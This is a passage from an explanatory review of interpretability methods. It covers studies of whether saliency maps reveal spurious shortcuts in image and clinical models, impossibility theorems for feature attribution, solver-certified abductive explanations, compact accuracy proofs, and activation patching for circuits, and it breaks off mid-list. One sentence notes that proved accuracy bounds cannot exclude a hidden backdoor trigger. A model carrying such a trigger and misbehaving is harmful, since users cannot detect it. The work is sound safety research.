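The fault was also easy for the testers to find, because a background fills most of the picture. In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three subtler faults: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a slight blur of the background. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. To confirm each fault, they added the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the class linked to the signal. They considered a model faulty if more than 85% of answers switched, and sound if fewer than 10% did.

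These are the similarity scores of four attribution methods for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map that shows only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Faulty model's map against the sound model's map, both of an untagged image | 0.35 to 0.75 |

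The first row shows that the maps can help somebody who suspects the tag and looks at a tagged image. They are much less useful given the second row, which shows that they also partly highlighted the tag for models that ignored it. With the plain gradient, a user would have to tell a similarity of 0.65 from one of 0.56. In the experiment with watermarked cats and dogs, the maps also tended to highlight whatever stood out. For the blur, even the faulty models' maps had little in common with the ideal map, scoring between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three datasets.

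The third row is about a user who doesn't suspect anything and sees only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. Their results support this conclusion for guided backpropagation, whose maps of the faulty and the sound model were very similar. The other three methods produced clearly different maps for the two models. But two sound models trained separately would also produce somewhat different maps, and a user who has only the faulty model can't make the comparison.

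*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown shortcuts, and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some of the explanations. Such scores can show that a heat map contains a trace of the shortcut, but the map only helps a person who notices that trace.

Adebayo and colleagues therefore ran a second user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Only some learned in advance what shortcuts the model might have. Participants saw either predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation, which were SmoothGrad heat maps, training examples and TCAV. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Training examples are the images that most influenced a prediction. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures, such as "hospital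 tag". The table gives the median willingness to recommend the model, again from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Faulty model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The study concludes that no method led unwarned people to reject the faulty model, and that only TCAV led warned people to do so. This is correct but slightly understates the effect of heat maps. People with heat maps rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, whether or not they had been warned, while people without explanations rated it no lower. TCAV produced the same gap. Warned TCAV users rated the faulty model below the midpoint because they were also more sceptical of the sound model. These comparisons are imprecise because they rely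 on medians on a five-point scale. The heat maps seem to have made people hesitate about the faulty model, but that hesitation would not stop a company from selling it.

### If you already suspect the tag

Adebayo and colleagues advise confirming a suspected shortcut by drawing the heat map for an image that contains it and for the class it is linked to. This works for visible signals. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, demonstrates it with a model that had learned to treat a white square in the corner as a sign of an automobile. When the square was present, the brightest point fell on it 96% of the time in a simple gradient map and 100% of the time in Grad-CAM, a method that scores coarser regions. Grad-CAM pointed to the same corner in 92% of images without the square, so a clean image can sometimes reveal a shortcut too, at least when the shortcut always appears in the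 same place.

But a user who suspects that a model relies on the square can check more simply, without a heat map, by comparing the model's accuracy on images with and without the square. The textbook's model was right on 98% of images with it and 63% of images without it. Adebayo and colleagues used a test of this kind to decide which of their models were faulty. Heat maps would be most valuable for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of, but the evidence that they work is weakest for those shortcuts.

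### Clinicians with biased advice

A doctor usually has to judge a patient with a model's advice on the screen, rather than judge the model itself. Helping the doctor reject or correct individual outputs is the third purpose on Haufe's list. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in JAMA in 2023. In an online survey, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

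Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with AI advice, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models with a deliberate bias. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive heat maps with the advice and 231 to receive the advice alone. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

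| | Advice only | Advice and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With biased advice, the group with heat maps did 2.3 points better than the group without them, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore did not show that heat maps help, but it did not rule out that they recover more than half of the loss from biased advice. Even with a gain of 7.2 points, the clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no AI.

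The researchers had made the fault easy to see. For a patient without pneumonia, the biased model's map highlighted the bones, which show a person's age, and not the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the advice. Most of the lost accuracy was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have.

The survey may overstate or understate how often people would catch a faulty model in a hospital. Someone who uses a model for months has many more chances to notice a pattern than someone who sees three biased cases. But real shortcuts may be harder to spot than a highlighted collarbone, and people on a busy ward have less time to look.

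Heat maps may also add little when the AI's advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

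### A limit that applies to every user

Training might help these people read the maps better, but it cannot remove a limit of some attribution methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that a user who relies on these methods' scores alone may do no better than guess at how a model behaves.

The theorem covers methods that satisfy the completeness axiom and are linear. Linearity means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

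The user wants to know what happens to the output when one feature moves within a certain range around its current value. Suppose the question is whether the output changes at all. The user looks at the scores and applies some rule, any rule, to decide. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule flags a model whose output does change, and specificity is the probability that it clears a model whose output doesn't. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. The theorem is that

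$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1 .$$

Tossing a coin achieves a sum of 1, and so does flagging every model.

The proof needs these conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value.
- The baseline gives some weight to values outside the range the user asks about.
- The possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways inside the range and continue outside it in straight-line pieces. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. Linear models are not, and for them the attributions reveal the behaviour correctly.

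A model with a single input shows why it is true. Let the input be the brightness of the corner where the tag might be, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The baseline is black, the current image has a brightness of 0.8, and the user wants to know whether the output changes between 0.7 and 0.9. Here are four models whose output runs in straight lines between the values shown:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.7 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 0.9 | Score |
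|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. Model A ignores the brightness and model B depends on it strongly, yet both get a score of 0. A rule that flags this score with probability $p$ catches B with probability $p$ and wrongly flags A with the same probability, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$. A high score is no more informative, since C and D both get 0.4 but only D responds to changes near the current image.

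The score depends on what the model does at the baseline, which is far away, while the question is about its behaviour nearby. The gradient does better because it is 0 for A and C and 2 for B and D. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always gives the right answer if the range is small enough. Over a wider range it can also fail, as it did for the patient who smokes 30 cigarettes a day.

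### How much the theorem matters in practice

The theorem covers the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also give two kinds of evidence that the methods can also be unreliable in more ordinary cases. They prove that for curves drawn at random from one very simple family, the score has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores showed which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

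The image experiments are less relevant to the horse photographs than they seem. They treated single pixels as features and changed each by up to a tenth of its range, whereas a tag covers many pixels and is either present or absent. The theorem also doesn't explain the failures in the user studies that used SmoothGrad, because SmoothGrad is not a complete method.

A user who suspects that a tag affects the model's output can also use the same image without the tag as the baseline. The theorem doesn't apply in this case, because the baseline lies within the range that the user asks about. The scores of the tag's pixels then add up to exactly the change in output that the tag causes. But the user could get the same number by running the model on both images and subtracting one output from the other.

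Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this sort of direct questioning and give it a guarantee. Suppose that a model's output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and that a change of $\varepsilon$ would matter. A test that tries $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$ never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n .$$

If the fraction is 0.04, 100 runs of the model give a sensitivity of 98%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary independently. In the paper's example with ten watermark pixels, a sensitivity above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. Pasting in a whole tag takes far fewer runs because it counts as a single change. The formula also requires a value for $L$, which is hard to establish for a large network.

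*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features that largely duplicate each other can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a hospital prints both a tag and a coloured border on every scan from its cancer ward. One training run may produce a model that relies on the tag, and the next an equally accurate model that relies on the border. A faithful ranking has to change between the two models, so an auditor who approved the first ranking has learned little about the retrained model.

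### Who or what failed?

A user study tests the tool, the instructions and the users together, so a bad result doesn't show which was at fault. Jabbour's clinicians may not have looked at the maps, may have looked without knowing what a highlighted collarbone meant, or may have understood and still trusted the advice. Each possibility calls for a different remedy, but all three are consistent with the same accuracy figures.

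Asking people for their reasons can narrow this down. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, most testers of the faulty model said that the map highlighted the wrong part of the image, but they often still did not reject the model. Perhaps they thought the background was a legitimate clue, or gave more weight to the model's good predictions than to the strange map.

Researchers could also change one component at a time, as the 2022 study did when it warned some participants about shortcuts. A hospital study could replace the heat map with a plain sentence such as "this model bases its estimate on the patient's age". If clinicians still followed the model's advice, redrawing the map would not help. If they stopped, the problem would be the map or the lack of instructions for reading it.

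Positive results also need careful interpretation. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, a limitation noted in the paper. A participant who trusted every recommendation would therefore have gotten a perfect score.

Ratings are even weaker evidence. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated heat maps from three differently trained models. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it led them to trust the classification. A map that raises trust is an improvement only if the model deserves that trust. If the model is faulty, the map could easily make the fault harder to catch. Such ratings were also a poor guide to real understanding in the wavy-curve experiment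 by Baer and colleagues.

Haufe and colleagues add that users may learn from a misleading map. If the map highlights a suppressor variable every time, an expert may come to believe this variable is a sign of the disease. If researchers then ask experts whether the maps look right, they would count the experts' agreement as a success.

### Better presentation and better training

Defenders of heat maps can reply that the studies tested crude versions on untrained people. Some evidence supports the claim that the versions were crude. SpRAy found the aeroplane padding in the same kind of heat maps that experts had already searched by eye, so the information was there, but the experts missed it because of how it was presented. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that heat maps have exposed visible shortcuts in medical models, but only after experts reviewed large sets of them by hand.

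Several recent tools summarise the maps for a whole dataset. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful regions and lists the average score of each region in a table. On two image datasets, this revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of cases. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises reading maps one by one because this assumes that people can see the shortcut. It instead uses statistics on how attributions rank the parts of an image. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) builds on that method and sorts images into groups with similar patterns, so that an auditor knows which to inspect first. These tools address the problem of users overlooking a shortcut, but not the problem of users seeing it and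 approving the model anyway.

Explanations sometimes help people resist bad advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that when the AI and a reader of a radiology report were both wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved the reader towards the right answer. The paper suggests that explanations make people reconsider their own judgement. The result is encouraging, but the participants were lay readers, not clinicians who had to make a diagnosis.

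There is less evidence on training. Suman Pal, a hospital doctor who was not involved in Jabbour's study, told The Hospitalist that more research should explore how to train clinicians to recognise what AI can and can't do. The warning in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues was a very light form of training, and it did not change the median ratings of people who saw heat maps. A course with practice on known faults might do more. Tests of such a course should include sound models as well as faulty ones, because people who learn to be suspicious may reject both. Among participants who saw no explanation, the warning lowered the median rating of the sound model from 4 to 3 and left that of the faulty model at 4.

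## Explanations and accuracy bounds backed by proof

An abductive explanation is a set of input values that forces the model to give the same output whatever values the other inputs take. A program must prove this before the user sees the explanation. A heat map, by contrast, comes with no guarantee that the highlighted pixels determine the model's output. Compact proofs use researchers' understanding of a network's inner workings to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

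### Input values that settle the output

Let $v$ be the case to explain, $f$ the model and $S$ a set of features. The set is sufficient if

$$\text{for every possible input } x:\quad x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v).$$

In words, every input that matches the case on the features in $S$ gets the same output. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, define an abductive explanation as a sufficient set that is minimal, so that dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee. The usual algorithm is simple:

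1. Start with every feature fixed at its value in the case.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value, and ask a solver whether any values of the free features would change the output.
3. If the solver proves that none would, leave the feature free. If it finds a counterexample, fix the feature again.
4. Continue until every feature has had its turn. Those still fixed are the explanation.

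A solver is a program that either finds values that meet a set of constraints or proves that none exist. Trying a million random combinations can't replace that proof, because it could miss the one combination that meets the constraints.

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if income is high and debt is low, or if there is a guarantor. An applicant has all three. If the algorithm starts with income, it can let income and then debt vary, because the guarantor alone secures approval. Letting the guarantor vary too would allow a rejection, so the explanation is "has a guarantor". If the algorithm starts with the guarantor instead, it can let that vary but must then keep income and debt fixed, so the explanation is "high income and low debt".

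Both explanations are correct and minimal, even though one is twice as long. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) and *Slice and Explain* (2026), which apply this algorithm to neural networks, also point out that a case can have several explanations. If a model approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 minimal explanations, one for each choice of ten conditions. So an explanation that leaves out income does not show that income is unimportant.

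The proof also does not help with suppressor variables. In the two-sensor seizure detector, an extreme reading from either sensor can flip the output, so the only abductive explanation contains both sensors. A user could still wrongly conclude that the second sensor carries information about seizures.

A rejected applicant will usually care more about contrastive explanations, which Yu and colleagues also define. These are minimal sets of features that could change the output if they took other values. For someone with a low income, high debt and no guarantor, there are two such sets: the guarantor alone, or income and debt together. Changing either set could lead the model to approve the loan.

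### Married men who are not in a family

The phrase "whatever the other inputs are" makes the guarantee expensive, because the solver has to consider combinations that never occur.

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000, trained on a few rows of census data. It predicts a high income for anyone who is married, a low income for any other man whose relationship is not "husband", and a high income for everyone else. For a separated man listed as "not in family", the explanation contains his sex, relationship and marital status. Marital status is included only because the solver allows for a married man who is "not in family", but every man with that entry in the sample data is separated. Adding this rule to the solver reduces the explanation to sex and relationship.

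Yu and colleagues find such rules automatically by removing the outcome from the training data and searching the remaining features for if-then rules that hold without exception. The solver then considers only inputs that obey these rules. The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for some of their models. A decision list is a series of if-then rules, boosted trees add up the votes of many small decision trees, and a binarized network is a neural network with heavily simplified numbers.

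| Dataset and model | Abductive, without rules | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, without rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Census income, binarized network | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| Lending, boosted trees | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Recidivism, decision list | 9.51 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

The contrastive explanations got longer, which is an improvement. Without the rules, changing only the marital status of the man in the toy example to "married" would give him a high predicted income. But he would then be a married man outside a family, so a realistic change also has to include his relationship.

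The shorter explanations are only as reliable as the rules they use. On new data, the rules held in more than 99% of cases on average, but an explanation that depends on three rules, each with 1% exceptions, could fail for up to 3% of people, who will tend to be people with unusual lives. Yu and colleagues sensibly compute which rules each explanation used, so that a reader can reject a rule that looks wrong. Under item iv of Haufe's list, a supplier would have to disclose those rules as assumptions.

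The rules can also significantly raise the estimated correctness of LIME and SHAP when a solver checks their explanations, because descriptions of people who could not exist no longer count as counterexamples.

### Allowing exceptions

A probabilistic version shortens explanations by requiring only that

$$P\big(f(X) = f(v) \mid X_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

where $X$ is a randomly drawn case and $\delta$ is the permitted share of exceptions. If 96% of the bank's high-income applicants have low debt, then "high income" is enough to explain an approval at $\delta = 5\%$.

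This gives up certainty, and the exceptions all fall in one group, the high-income applicants with high debt and no guarantor, all of whom the model rejects. Like the coverage of a prediction interval, the guarantee holds on average but can fail badly for one group. The relaxed version also requires knowing how often each combination occurs, which the strict version doesn't.

The simple algorithm may also no longer find a minimal set, because adding a feature to a sufficient set can make it insufficient, which is impossible in the strict version. Suppose that only 80% of high-income boat owners have low debt, and that guarantors are rare. For an applicant with a high income, low debt and a boat, the algorithm might first try to free debt. That leaves "high income and a boat", which is right only about 80% of the time, so the algorithm fixes debt again. It then frees the boat and, if low debt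 alone is not enough, ends with "high income and low debt", even though "high income" would have been enough by itself.

### How large a network can a solver handle?

The algorithm calls the solver once per feature, and for a neural network each call is a hard search. Freeing many features at once would save time, but features that can each be freed alone may not be safe to free together. In the loan example, the algorithm can free the guarantor or the income, but not both.

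*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an existing exact method took 14 seconds per image on a handwritten-digit network with about 8,000 parameters, and three minutes on a small traffic-sign network. The method ran out of time or memory on a network with five convolutional layers that classifies small photographs.

Their own method replaces the exact solver with quickly computed limits on the output. These limits are always valid, but if they are too wide to rule out a change in the output, the program keeps the pixel fixed. The explanation is therefore still provably sufficient, but may include pixels it doesn't need. On the network that the exact method could not handle, the main search took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor, and on average more than half of the 1,024 pixels stayed in the explanation.

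These guarantees are also much narrower than the one for the loan. They hold only if the free pixels change slightly, by up to 5% of the brightness range for the digits and less than 1% for the photographs, so they don't cover what the network would do if the rest of the picture were black. The size of the permitted change also affects the length of the explanation. If it is so small that no change can flip the output, the minimal explanation is empty. A supplier could therefore make explanations look short by permitting only tiny changes, and a buyer can compare the lengths of two tools' explanations only if both tools permitted the same amount of change.

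*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) saves time differently by starting with a much smaller version of the network and refining it only where necessary. The explanations are still provably sufficient for the original network.

Solvers can also check claims about a network's internal parts. Researchers often attribute a behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the network's components, and support the claim with experiments on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for circuits whose output provably stays close to that of the whole network for every input in a small region around the samples. When they applied the same check to circuits found by sampling alone, only 9.5% to 46.5% passed, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits were slightly larger, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes instead of less than a second. This study, too,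 used small image networks, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification techniques remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

### A correct explanation can still be the wrong one to show

Explanations that are proven correct can still differ in how many cases they cover. Boumazouza and colleagues overlook this when they argue that size is the only measure left for comparing such explanations, and that smaller is strictly better. Suppose 5% of the bank's applicants have a guarantor, while 40% have a high income and low debt. A loan officer who learns the shorter explanation can predict the model's decision for 5% of applicants, but one who learns the longer explanation can predict it for 40%.

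Having several correct explanations is a more serious problem when a reviewer suspects unfairness. If the loan rule had the condition "is related to the branch manager" instead of the guarantor condition, an applicant with a high income, low debt and a cousin who manages the branch would have two minimal explanations. The bank could show the reviewer the one that leaves out the family relationship. That explanation would be true and come with a proof, but it wouldn't tell the reviewer about the relationship.

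If "high income and low debt" is proved sufficient for approval, the reviewer knows that no applicant with those values is rejected because of their sex, their postcode or anything else in the record. But to rule out sex discrimination across all applicants, the reviewer needs to know whether changing an applicant's sex alone can ever change the decision. A solver that can handle the model can check this directly, without producing an explanation.

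Whether people understand the explanations is a separate question. Wolf, Galanti and Hazan (2019) define several mathematical properties of explanations in *A Formal Approach to Explainability*, but concede that they cannot formalise whether an explanation is understandable to humans. Yu and colleagues define interpretability as conciseness and call shorter explanations "presumably easier to interpret by humans". That is plausible for three facts about a loan applicant, but much less so for the digits, where even the improved method's explanations average 114 to 224 pixels.

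The bank could find out with a forward simulation test in which only some of its loan officers get the explanations. The proof ensures that the explanations are correct, so if the officers who get them do no better than the others, the bank knows to look at how it selects and presents them.

### From understanding a network to bounding its accuracy

Abductive explanations treat the model as a formula to search. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from an account of how a network works inside and use it to prove that

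$$\text{accuracy}(M) \geq b$$

for a particular network $M$ and a stated distribution of inputs. Two such proofs are always available. One sets $b = 0$ and requires no work. The other runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes far too long for most networks. A compact proof is one that costs much less than running every input and still gives a useful $b$.

The proof combines a mathematical argument with a calculation. The argument shows that a certain program, given the parameters of any network of the right type, never outputs a number higher than that network's accuracy. Running the program on $M$ then gives $b$. The researchers' account of the mechanism guides the shortcuts in the program, but the argument doesn't depend on the account being true. If the account is wrong, $b$ comes out low, possibly zero, but is still a valid lower bound on $M$'s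 accuracy. This is an advantage over heat maps, which can make a bad model look good when they are wrong.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has only about 8,300 parameters and 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to run them all. Their true accuracy averaged 99.92%.

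An attention layer copies information from the four numbers to the output, in proportions that the network computes. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. If the input is 12, 47, 5 and 33, practically all the attention goes to 47, and the network copies it to the output. The task is harder when the numbers are close. With 46, 46, 46 and 47, the largest number gets only 53% of the attention.

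Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof, which use this account to different degrees. These are the average results for four of them:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| "Cubic" | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| "Sub-cubic" | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| "Sub-cubic" without a refinement | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

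The cubic proof relies on the network's structure. Gross and colleagues show that the network must get an input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, each containing at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The program therefore checks on the order of 64³ combinations instead of 64⁴. With ten numbers instead of four, there would be 64¹⁰ inputs to run, but still only on the order of 64³ combinations to check.

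The sub-cubic proofs also rely on attention rising with the size of a number, more or less regardless of the last number in the input. The program can therefore group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them, so it needs even fewer checks.

A better understanding of the mechanism should yield a shorter proof, because a prover who knows which differences between inputs don't matter can check thousands of inputs together. With no knowledge of the mechanism, the prover has to check every input separately.

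Each shortcut weakens the accuracy bound, because the program must use the worst case for whatever it no longer checks. Suppose two parts of a network contribute $y$ and $-y$ to a score, with $y$ anywhere between −10 and 10. The total is always zero, but a program that finds the worst case for each part separately gets a lower bound of −20. The refinement in the table reduces this kind of error by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before finding the worst case. It doubles the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

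The results support the idea that these bounds can measure how well a network is understood. Many of the proofs replace a table of attention scores with a much simpler pattern. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be higher for networks whose scores fitted the pattern better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing any account of a network's mechanism. The tightness of the bound measures the account's accuracy, and the shortness of the proof measures its simplicity. Both are necessary because running the network on every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding of the mechanism.

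When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices behind the attention scores separately, the small errors could have compounded in the worst case. This made the bound useless, even though the actual errors stayed small. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice. They also say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### Harder tasks and larger networks

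*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later applied the method to networks whose mechanism is harder to understand, using it to compare rival explanations of the same networks. The networks' task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Across 100 networks, the new explanation gave an average lower bound on accuracy of 50.4%, while an earlier explanation gave 0% every time. Computing the new explanation's bound took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input.

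The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. When the researchers inspected the networks, they found that 45 of the 100 didn't work as the new explanation described. The average bound for the other 55 was 91.7%. The researchers had thus learned from the failed proofs that there were networks they didn't understand. But they caution against reading too much into a bound of zero, because whoever translates an informal explanation into a proof may do it clumsily. The earlier explanation contains correct observations that its bound doesn't reflect.

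In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with a multilayer perceptron, a type of layer that the maximum-finding networks lack and that holds a large share of the parameters in most language models. The network added numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. They found that the layer's neurons act like the thin rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. Using this account, they proved that the relative error of the estimate is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the component. The actual error was 3% to 5%. A bound below 100% shows that the account captures some of what the layer does, but these bounds are more than ten times the actual error.

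In all these cases, people had to work out the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the activity of many layers at once as a combination of separate features. In principle, the procedure works for any model that has a crosscoder. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories, it gave meaningful bounds within individual perceptron layers but not for the whole model. The main obstacle is that several features usually act on the same neuron, and the proof has to assume the worst case for how they interact.

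Other researchers prove narrower results about larger models instead of bounding the whole model's accuracy. People often interpret a language model through a simpler stand-in network that imitates one of its layers and has active features they can label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved limits on how far such stand-ins can deviate from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, when someone replaces words with synonyms. In an early layer, the limit was about as large as the changes the synonyms caused in GPT-2 itself. In later layers, it was much larger. The looseness of the proof isn't the only reason for this, because deliberate attacks also found large deviations there.

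Retraining one stand-in with the proof in mind cut the limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20 after a rewording. Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to GPT-2, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the mildest rewordings. Their proofs treat each layer separately, using a range of activity estimated from examples, because verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the entire model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) have a similar aim for attention. Their *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* extends observations about a single input to proved statements about a limited set of variations.

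### What a proved accuracy is worth

Compact proofs are hard to recommend as a way to measure accuracy. Testing one of the maximum-finding networks on 10,000 random inputs would typically reveal about eight mistakes, which would put its accuracy between roughly 99.8% and 99.97% with 95% confidence. The cubic proof is certain, but it establishes only that accuracy is at least 95.3%.

A bound on average accuracy doesn't rule out rare, disastrous failures that random tests miss, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, though certainty about those would be very valuable. A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and a trigger could be just one of those inputs. The bound also assumes that every input is equally likely. If users mostly enter numbers that are close together, the real error rate could be much higher, and Gross and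 colleagues would have to prove a new bound for that distribution.

The method is better suited to confirming that researchers understand a network. A short proof with a tight bound is strong evidence that they do, and the comparison of rival explanations shows that the method can also reveal gaps in their understanding. Under Haufe's item i, a supplier should state the purpose as confirming understanding, not "assuring accuracy". Someone who used this understanding to repair the network, for instance, would still have to test whether the repair works.

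A proof of accuracy also needs a formal definition of the right answer, and faster computers won't remove that requirement. The largest of four numbers is easy to define formally, but whether a patient will survive can't be defined in terms of the patient's record. A hospital could prove a bound only for past patients whose outcomes it knows, and for them it can run the model and count the mistakes instead.

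## Circuits in language models: control comparisons and causal assumptions

Nobody has yet produced a compact proof for a whole language model, so researchers rely mostly on experiments to learn how one works. Many of them look for a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out a particular task. The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, which continues "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a small group of attention heads, the units in an attention layer that copy information from one word to another. In their account, some heads suppress the repeated name and others copy the remaining name to the output.

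A full circuit claim identifies the components that produce a behavior and the algorithm they carry out. The usual experiments provide good evidence that certain components matter, but much weaker evidence that no others do or that the proposed algorithm is correct.

### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest experiment is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or another uninformative value. If the model then stops answering "Mary", that is evidence that the component contributed to the answer. But the rest of the network may never have received an output of zero from that component in training, so the model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

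Activation patching uses a more realistic replacement. An activation is the output of a component for a particular input. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that changes the answer, such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, Mary gave an apple to".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
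4. Measure how far the output moves back towards "Mary".

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the effect of component $k$ as a difference between two runs:

$$\Delta(k) = F(\text{corrupted prompt with the saved activation at } k) - F(\text{corrupted prompt}).$$

Here $F$ is a score, such as the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Suppose it is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching a single head raises the score from −3 to 1, it restores four of the six points lost. Lan and colleagues warn that measuring probabilities instead of logits, the raw numbers from which probabilities are computed, can change which components look most important.

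To test a whole circuit, researchers run the original prompt and replace the activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt. They call the circuit faithful if the output hardly changes. They can also knock out the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Engineers had deliberately built two of the circuits into a network, and researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. The strict tests were:

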